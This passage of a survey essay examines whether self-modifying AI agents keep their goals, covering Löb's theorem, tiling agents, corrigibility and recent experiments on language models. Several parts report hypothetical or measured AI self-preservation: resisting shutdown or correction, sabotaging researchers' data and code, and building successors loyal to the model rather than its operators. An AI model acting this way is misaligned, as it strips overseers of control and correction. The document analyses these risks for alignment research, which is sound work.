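Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, describe a more basic difficulty. Suppose the archive program treats a damaged book only after proving, in a formal system T, that the treatment is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. By inspecting the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will use only treatments that T proves to be safe. To conclude that these treatments really will be safe, it needs a further principle:

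If T proves that a treatment is safe, then the treatment is safe.

The program acts on this principle every day, but it can't prove the principle in general. The logician Martin Löb showed that if a system like T proves "if T proves S, then S", it also proves S. The program can therefore establish the principle only for treatments that it can already prove safe. It would have to check every treatment itself before trusting the successor to use it, which defeats much of the purpose of building a successor.

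Löb's theorem is surprising because the principle sounds harmless. Suppose T does prove the principle for one statement S, such as "soaking books in acid is safe". Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S". Someone working within T can then argue as follows:

1. Suppose T proves L. T can also verify that it does, and from these two facts it proves S.
2. By the principle, S is then true.
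3. So if T proves L, then S. But this is what L states, so T has now proved L.
4. By the argument in step 1, T therefore proves S.

The argument holds whether or not acid is safe. If the program could prove the principle for every treatment, it would also prove every treatment safe, so its proofs couldn't distinguish safe treatments from unsafe ones. Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency is the special case in which S is a contradiction.

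*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) discusses the wider problem. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't predict exactly what something much more intelligent than themselves will do. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor therefore has to trust it for general reasons, without working out each of its actions in advance. Fallenstein and Soares use formal proof as a simple model of very reliable reasoning, but don't expect practical agents to rely on proof alone.

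### Partial ways around the obstacle

The program can still accept a new version of its code if it proves that the new version will always give the same outputs as the old one, only sooner, because it then doesn't have to prove that those outputs are right. This covers many ways of making a program faster, but not a successor that makes better decisions.

The maker could also use a stronger system than its successor does. Let T₁ be T together with the principle that whatever T proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ together with the same principle about T₁. A program that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T, but that last program can't approve another that uses T. A program that started with T₁₀₀ could make a hundred handovers, but each successor could prove less than the one before it, so an agent that was supposed to improve itself would slowly lose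 some of its power to reason.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe constructions that avoid a fixed limit, for instance by leaving the number of remaining levels unspecified. But an agent that trusts its successors too easily can run into the "procrastination paradox". Suppose it has to press a button at some point, no matter when. It proves that if it doesn't press the button today, its successor will make sure it gets pressed later. So it leaves the job to its successor, which reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. Lattimore and Hutter's agent also waited forever, but because its preferences kept changing, whereas these agents want the same thing throughout.

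Another approach replaces proof with probability. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2013) showed that a reasoner could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be accurate to within any margin, however small. The paper proved that such an assignment exists but gave no practical way to calculate it. Later research on tiling, in which an agent passes a property on to every successor, has looked for other solutions.

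An agent that accepts strong evidence in place of proof can build the successor and test it. This avoids the Löbian obstacle, but the agent may make small errors of choice like those Tětek and colleagues studied.

### Declining to improve

Omohundro expected a self-modifying agent to want to improve itself. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. People worry that a more capable AI system could have goals that conflict with theirs and take resources they need. Salib points out that an AI system would face the same danger if it built a more capable version of itself.

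Salib considers several ways a system might try to avoid this danger. One is to copy its own goal into the more capable system it builds. If a paperclip maker does this with the goal "maximise the paperclips that I make", the two systems become competitors, because "I" refers to a different system in each copy. Salib thinks such goals are likely to be common, since training usually rewards a system for what it does itself.

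The maker could instead train the new system with exactly the same reward signal, or retrain itself, but training doesn't always produce the goal that the signal rewards. Salib describes an AI system that researchers trained to open chests with keys. During training, chests always outnumbered keys, so the system learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers put it in a place with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

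The paperclip maker's training might have taught it to value bending metal into paperclips. If it trained a successor on the same reward, the successor might discover that casting was more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the maker would consider it a failure. The maker can't easily copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. This difficulty comes from current machine learning and need not affect an agent that can write down its goal.

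Salib acknowledges that some improvements are safer. A system could make exact copies of itself, although the copies might compete, or behave as a group in ways that none of them wanted. It could also run on faster hardware, which he considers relatively low-risk. He adds, however, that people might notice the construction work, and that running much faster might change what the system cares about.

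### Three abilities and the order in which they arrive

According to Salib, a system's behaviour depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. The table groups the six possible orders.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise the risk, align | Improves itself, then pauses until it can align the result |
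| Improve, align, recognise the risk | Improves itself without a pause |
| Recognise the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align the result |
| Recognise the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve itself |
| Align first, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely. To recognise the risk, a system needs to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs both that understanding and advanced skill in machine learning. Alignment seems harder still, because there are probably many more ways to build a capable system than to build one that also has the right goals. He adds that most people can follow the arguments about AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, which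 was available when he was writing, showed a similar pattern, since it could explain the risk but didn't seem very good at machine-learning research. Its performance is weak evidence about later systems.

He predicts that progress will pause once systems reach roughly human ability, at least if the systems get their way. People would then have a chance to solve alignment first. He would also be reassured if alignment turned out to be likely to come before self-improvement. That would mean alignment was easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon.

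Competition could still push AI systems to improve themselves when none of them wants to. Salib suggests that they might handle this pressure better than people do, because they could show each other their code and there might be very few of them at first. People might keep building more capable systems, and he suggests that existing systems might try to prevent this by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code.

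### How much risk an agent will accept

Salib's argument is a reason for caution, but an agent following the rule of present standards doesn't need to be certain that a successor would share its goal before building it. Suppose the archive program expects to save 1,000 books as it is. An improved successor would save 5,000 if it shared the program's goal and none if it didn't. If p is the probability that it would share the goal, the successor would save an expected 5,000p books, so the program builds it if p is above 20%.

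The program will accept more risk if its own prospects are poor. If people were about to switch it off and it expected to save only 100 books, it would build the successor at any probability above 2%. Salib argues that because people tend to stop running old systems when they have better ones, a system has a reason to obstruct their research. The same threat might lead a system to gamble on a successor it doesn't fully trust.

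A danger deters an agent only if the agent recognises it and also cares about what it would lose. The archive program doesn't care whether it survives, as long as the books do, and Salib accepts that a system might willingly let a perfectly aligned successor replace it. The one-day stamp maker can foresee that its subagent will take it apart at one minute past midnight, but it builds the subagent anyway.

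The argument is strongest for a large change such as retraining, which could alter many of the agent's goals at once, and much weaker for a small patch that corrects a single fault. An agent that refused to retrain itself might still replace a slow search routine or fix a bug in its arithmetic, if it could test the new code without handing over control.

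## Does a safe and stable agent need any irrationality?

Many of the designs so far try to make an agent safe by limiting it, for example with a short horizon, an inaccurate model or incomplete preferences. One commenter under *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* knew of no irrationality that would make an AI system safe, useful and stable once it could modify itself or build subagents. An argument for this view has four premises:

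1. An agent that can modify itself removes features that it expects to make it do worse by its own standards.
2. The irrational features that designers rely on for safety do make an agent do worse by its own standards.
3. Safety that rests on those features therefore doesn't last.
4. An agent whose goals and decision rule already recommend safe conduct has no reason to stop behaving safely.

If all this is true, designers should look for an agent whose goals and decision rule make it behave safely, so that its safety doesn't depend on any irrationality.

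The short essay *Why Reflective Stability is Important* illustrates the danger of relying on a limitation to keep a system safe. In its example, a system searches for useful programs in a loop that runs exactly 100 times. The designer has proved that a search of this length can't find a malicious program that would take over the system. But a longer search gives better results, so the system raises the limit, and the proof no longer applies. The designer could forbid self-modification, but that rule would also be part of the system and might fail under the same pressure.

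The argument implies that a safe agent needs no irrationality, but a safe agent could still have some. The archive program could be safe and still be certain that 51 is prime. If it never has to factor 51, it loses nothing by this error and has no reason to remove it.

The argument also doesn't show that anyone can build a safe and fully rational agent. For instance, if no rational agent would accept correction from people, a safe agent might need some irrationality.

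### Which limitations an agent removes

The premise that an agent removes whatever it expects to make it do worse is close to the rule of present standards. It holds for an agent that maximises and can predict what a rewrite will do. Satisficers and Gödel machines are exceptions, but designers could hardly rely on either to keep an irrationality, since a satisficer may still choose the rewrite later and a Gödel machine may find the proof it needs to make the rewrite.

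An agent can also misjudge what makes it do worse, as the counter-inductor misjudges its forecasts. A commenter on *Why Reflective Stability is Important* said that an agent might likewise use a bad decision theory to conclude, incorrectly, that the theory is the best one.

Safety features often don't make an agent do worse by its own standards. The one-day stamp maker loses nothing it cares about by ignoring tomorrow, and Thornley's neutral agent even has a slight reason to stay neutral. The argument still works with the weaker premise that the agent has little or no reason to keep these features, because a small side benefit of dropping them is then enough to make it do so.

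Subagents make this worse. The commenter who knew of no safe irrationality imagined an agent that cares only about the next hour and builds a subagent that cares only about the first hour after its own creation. In this scenario, the subagent has taken over the universe aeons later and is putting all its resources into time travel and worrying that its clock is wrong. Krueger replied that an agent concerned only with its present decision probably shouldn't build subagents at all, except incidentally. Whether it would build one depends on what it can gain immediately, as it did for the stamp maker.

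A false belief that protects itself is a better counterexample to the argument. Suppose designers make the archive program certain, whatever the evidence, that 1,000 books will burn if it ever ignores an order to stop. The program then obeys every order. It also rejects any successor without the belief, because it thinks that successor might ignore an order and cause the fire. dxu's agent could leave its successor to find out about 51 for itself, but this program thinks its successor could find out about the fire only by causing it.

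This irrational feature supports safe conduct and survives self-modification, but it doesn't make the program safe. The program saves fewer books after it stops, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from giving the order to stop, perhaps by disconnecting its microphone. The designers could add another false belief about microphones, but they would also have to anticipate every other way to block the order.

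### Relying on a limitation anyway

Krueger treats irrationality as a form of capability control, which means keeping an AI system safe by restricting what it can do. For example, designers could give a system a short horizon or restrict the hypotheses it can consider. He thinks intelligence and rationality may be only loosely related. If so, a very capable system could still have such limitations. If these limitations worked, the remaining problem would mostly be getting everybody to use them.

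Krueger worries that limits designers place on an agent might fail unexpectedly, even without self-modification. An agent can regain an ability its designers removed by using whatever is available. He recalled an agent with no memory that learned to store information in its surroundings. A commenter recalled a similar simulated robot that periodically lost its memory and stored information in the position of its arms.

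Demski replied that people who rely on a limitation should bear the burden of proof. He thought that even a 1% chance that AI systems tend to become more rational would have most of the same practical implications as certainty. So a plan that depends on AI systems not becoming more rational should come with strong arguments that they won't, or with some technology to prevent it. He accepted that there must be some reason to raise the worry, since nobody needed to prove that atomic bombs wouldn't become rational before testing one. For AI, his reason was that intelligence and goal-directed behaviour tend to go together in nature. He added that even if one system stayed limited, somebody could use the same technology to build another that didn't.

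Krueger answered that researchers should try to reduce risk as fast as possible rather than insist on solutions that deserve high confidence. This is a good reason to add a limitation as an extra safeguard, but Demski's objection still applies to plans that fail completely if the limitation disappears.

Hubinger was more optimistic about one kind of limitation. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), he defended agents whose objective concerns only their own next action. Such an agent might try to match what HCH, a person who can consult simulated copies of themselves, would do. It could plan and predict as well as any other optimiser to find the closest match, but it would have no incentive to deceive anyone for the sake of a later result.

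Hubinger attached three conditions. The agent must not come to care about later results by cooperating with agents whose decisions correlate with its own. It must not want to turn itself into a different sort of agent or create other agents that care about the long term. He thought they were not very hard to meet, and he offered LCDT as proof that one agent could meet all three. But an LCDT agent refuses a rewrite only if the rewrite has no side benefit, so it meets the condition on self-modification only weakly. Hubinger didn't expect the final design to look much like LCDT.

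Yudkowsky asked how an agent like this could do anything important, such as designing microscopic machines that have to work together for hours or days. He endorsed another commenter's summary of his objection, which was that if a plan succeeds in having specific effects far in the future, something must have reasoned about those effects. Hubinger agreed that the agent would have to reason about them, but said it would do so only to get its next action right.

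John Wentworth expected Yudkowsky to answer that imitating HCH just moves the far-sighted reasoning into HCH, which would then be either dangerous or not capable enough. Hubinger thought HCH was safe but probably too weak, and suggested giving the agent a more powerful objective based on it. dxu, arguing as he thought Yudkowsky would, said that a good imitation of something deceptive would also be deceptive. Hubinger replied that the agent should be made to imitate something that wouldn't deceive people. Imitation would still be worthwhile, because something like HCH is too inefficient to run directly.

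On this answer, the agent's safety depends on what it imitates. On the usual view, a goal that concerns only one's next action is narrow but not irrational. If Hubinger's agent worked, it would therefore be safe mainly because acting safely served its goal, as in the last premise of the argument.

### Decision rules that tile

An agent whose goals and decision rule recommend safe conduct will keep behaving safely only if it keeps both. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee that it will keep them when others can read its code. A CDT agent that expects to meet a predictor replaces its decision rule, so any safe conduct that depended on the old rule may disappear.

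In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for agents that have no reason to make such a change. They divide an agent into moments, each of which makes one decision. An earlier moment "trusts" a later one if it would not prefer to change the later moment's decision-making, given the modifications available. A set of properties "tiles" if the earlier moments of an agent with those properties trust the later ones. The properties then repeat over time, like tiles across a floor.

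The theorems are about UDT, which chooses the response the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, CDT and EDT agents refuse because paying would only lose them $10. Both would therefore gain by committing to pay before the toss. A UDT agent pays without needing to make that commitment.

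A version called UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is "fair", meaning that the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behavior. Suppose that under one policy a robot alters its own circuits with a soldering iron, and under another it only pretends to, then acts exactly as the altered robot would have. An observer couldn't tell these policies apart, so in a fair world they are worth the same. This assumption rules out some of the side benefits that undermined other designs, such as new code that uses less electricity.

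The proof is short because a UDT 1.1 agent makes only one decision. It works out its response to every possible observation in advance, which no realistic agent could do, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict.

UDT 1.0, an earlier version, chooses each response separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then learns that it is having a second turn. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Let r be the probability that it pressed red the first time. On the second turn, red is worth 5r dollars in expectation and green 10(1 − r), so the agent presses red if r is above 2/3. An agent that expected this would gain by rewriting itself to press green on both turns.

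Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself under these assumptions:

- A rewrite changes only one other response and can't cause further rewrites.
- Making a rewrite is worth the same as pretending to make it and then giving the new response anyway.
- The response that looks best by itself is also best when the agent takes its other response into account.
- The agent knows that it will choose by the rule of UDT 1.0, though not what it will choose.
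- The agent expects its own choice of response to be worth at least as much as the best response available.

A rewrite can then do no better than make the agent give the best response later, and the agent already expects to do that.

The assumption that the agent can judge the value of its own later choice is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They present their theorems as sketches. Their agents avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs, but they also have to reason about their own probabilities, which is hard to do consistently. A real agent that has not yet had time to think may start with almost arbitrary beliefs, and under UDT it would keep the commitments that looked best given those beliefs.

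An agent that tiles may still be dangerous, because these theorems apply equally to a UDT agent that wants to burn books and one that wants to save them.

### Can a fixed goal recommend being corrected?

Designers will probably make some mistake in an agent's goals, so a safe agent has to let them fix it. This requirement is the hardest problem for the premise that an agent's goals can make it safe. Yudkowsky doubts that any fixed goal would make an agent willing to be corrected, because the agent would judge each correction by the goal it already has.

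Suppose the archive program's goal is to save as many books as possible, and its staff decide to correct it so that it looks after maps as well. It estimates that it will save 1,000 books if it stays as it is and 600 if it is corrected. It will therefore resist the correction if it can do so by losing fewer than 400 books.

The designers could make the program uncertain about its goal instead. Suppose its goal is to protect whatever the staff value, and it estimates a 70% chance that they value only books. It will accept a correction, because their request to look after maps is evidence about what they value. But after watching them for years, it may be 99.9% sure that it knows what they value. If its method of working this out is faulty, it may be wrong, and it will then treat the correction as the staff's mistake.

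*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) notes that early research failed to find a utility function that was reflectively stable, indifferent to shutdown and still directed at some other goal. Utility indifference, for example, removes the agent's reason to resist shutdown, but also its reason to preserve that indifference in a successor. The failure to find a suitable utility function doesn't prove that none exists.

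If no expected-utility maximisers have safe goals, the premise about an agent with safe goals is still true, but it applies to none of them. To build a safe agent, designers would have to depart from expected utility theory, as Thornley does by proposing an agent that doesn't rank lives of different lengths against each other. A safe agent would then need to be irrational by the standard of expected utility theory.

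Christiano is more hopeful. He thinks that willingness to be corrected forms a broad basin of attraction, so an agent that starts near it will tend to move closer. Suppose the archive program's goal is to be an assistant its staff would approve of, but it wrongly predicts that they won't mind if it deletes its records. When they object, it has reason to correct the mistake and to make its successors easy to correct too. A program with a slightly wrong goal about books would instead resist having that goal corrected.

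A commenter on Krueger's essay either misunderstood or didn't believe this argument. The commenter pictured the possible goals of an AI system as a flat plain with dangerous areas scattered across it. In this picture, no force moves the system in any particular direction, so its designers should start it somewhere safe and try to keep it from moving. Each goal could have a higher-level goal that keeps it in place, but nothing would correct the highest-level goal if it drifted.

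After reading dxu's examples, the commenter accepted several exceptions. Random changes would favour goals that many different programs could implement, and an agent that programs its successors would favour goals that are easy to program and debug. An agent could therefore lose a safe goal without having a reason to give it up. None of these forces obviously favours willingness to be corrected.

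Christiano's argument works best for mistakes that don't affect how the agent responds to correction. The program that deleted its records still listened when the staff objected. If it had instead learned to listen only to people it judged well informed, it might have dismissed the staff's objection to that rule. The basin seems real for some mistakes, but nobody knows how wide it is, because that depends on how many possible mistakes affect the agent's response to correction.

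Demski and colleagues describe willingness to be corrected as a kind of trust. When a person tries to change an AI system, the system should not want to prevent, encourage or otherwise manipulate the change. It would then trust the person's decision as a UDT agent trusts its own decisions at other times. Their theorems don't establish this kind of trust between an AI system and a person, because they concern an agent that knows its later decisions will follow the same rule and serve the same utility function. An AI system can't assume either of these things about a person's decisions.

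### Leaving the problem to a human-level reasoner

Even an agent with good goals might lose them through a careless rewrite. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano argues that preventing this doesn't need much special research. He imagines an AI system that shares people's values and can estimate any quantity as well as they can, including the value of building a particular successor. If its estimates of that value aren't predictably too high or too low, the system will take the right amount of care. He concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or can safely leave it to an AI system at that level.

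One objection is that an agent may rewrite itself so many times that even a small chance of error becomes dangerous. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of corruption would be about 10% after ten rewrites and about 99% after 500. Christiano replies that the number of important rewrites should be small. Ten improvements of 30% each would make a system almost 14 times as efficient, and by then it would be so much better at designing AI that its earlier work would be obsolete. An older version could also watch its successor work. He thinks few bugs would change a system's goals while leaving its behavior almost normal.

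Another objection is that an AI system might reject some valid way of reasoning and then build successors that reject it too. Christiano replies that any system trying to make accurate predictions will tend to adopt whatever ways of reasoning predict well. The counter-inductor wouldn't adopt them, but he has in mind systems that estimate quantities at least as well as people do, and the counter-inductor doesn't.

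Christiano's argument supports the premise that an agent with safe goals will keep them. But it starts from a system that already shares people's values, so it doesn't help anyone build one.

### Early tests on language models

Most of these arguments concern idealised agents. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as an open question how far goals persist over many updates when language models revise the process that improves them. Researchers have begun to test smaller parts of the question.

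Lucassen and colleagues asked whether such problems might appear in language models before those models could take over research on AI safety. A good planner abandons a strategy when reconsidering it would change the planner's next step. They worry that an AI system that gets better at this may begin to reconsider its highest-level aims as well as its methods. If the system would reject those aims after examining them, better planning would make it unsafe.

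The researchers first tested when models reconsider a method. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had to solve quadratic equations, starting by factoring and switching to the quadratic formula only if necessary. The researchers interrupted them at intervals to ask whether to change approach. GPT-4 became more likely to recommend a change just before it switched, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. In a second test, models repeatedly chose among three options with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but no version of GPT-4 was consistently best.

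The test closest to self-modification was for circular preferences like those of Omohundro's traveller. The researchers drew 50 random sets of six cards from the game Dominion and asked each model which card in each pair it would rather have. GPT-4's preferences contained far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo's. When the researchers showed GPT-4 a cycle and asked whether it wanted to keep or remove it, GPT-4 chose removal 100% of the time with all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not always choose removal.

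This fits the premise that more capable agents remove features that could make them do worse. The support is weak because the models only answered a question and didn't change themselves, and preferences about cards have little to do with safety. Both models are also several generations old now. Lucassen and colleagues thought the result could mean either that more capable models are approaching a stable set of preferences that still lets people correct them, or that they are losing the inconsistencies that make them correctable.

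In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six newer models rewrite their system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, wrote new versions, tested them in conversations, and either adopted a version or declared it had finished. Stroganov ran this 54 times, telling the model to become happier, to become better, or to do whatever it liked.

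The models declared themselves finished in 31 of the runs. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in all 18 of theirs, but GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. In a run that Stroganov extended, GPT-4o was still making changes after 101 rounds. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, and no model wrote a prompt that favoured deception or seeking power. But in 22 runs, a model dropped the words for at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) that an earlier version had included.

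The models also judged their own rewrites poorly. Stroganov generated answers under the old and new prompts and had the same model compare them without being told which was which. None of the 20 GPT-4o changes he sampled produced an answer the judge could reliably prefer. GPT-5.1's new prompts gave worse answers in 8 of 18 comparisons and better ones in 3. None of the models' 631 notes on their tests and decisions mentioned that a difference between two versions might be due to chance. The models are therefore more like the imperfect choosers that Tětek and colleagues studied than the idealised agents in most of the theory.

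Honesty persisted in these prompts, but that doesn't show it would survive deeper self-modification. The models couldn't change their weights, the numbers set in training, so the same trained network judged every new version. Stroganov also measured what the prompts said, not how the models behaved when following them.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, changed the weights themselves by training five openly available models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. In one version, "I" meant the model's weights, and in others it meant its goal, its preferences or the whole family of models it belonged to. The statements contained no preferences, intentions or value judgements. The researchers then asked the models to choose between options in imaginary situations, usually 64 times each.

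The trained models became more protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. Those trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. Those trained to identify with their goal rejected a new goal only 8 points more often.

In another situation, the model had built a more capable successor and had to decide whom the successor would serve. Before this training, the models chose to have it follow the human operator 96% of the time. Models trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences chose this only 41% to 46% of the time, and about as often they trained the successor to be a continuation of themselves.

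A small amount of purely descriptive training weakened the models' willingness to be corrected, which is a reason to doubt that this willingness is very robust in present models. The results count only slightly against Christiano's basin of attraction, because Hao and Ho changed the models from outside, whereas Christiano's claim is about what a model that wants to be correctable would do to itself. The choices were also hypothetical, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once.
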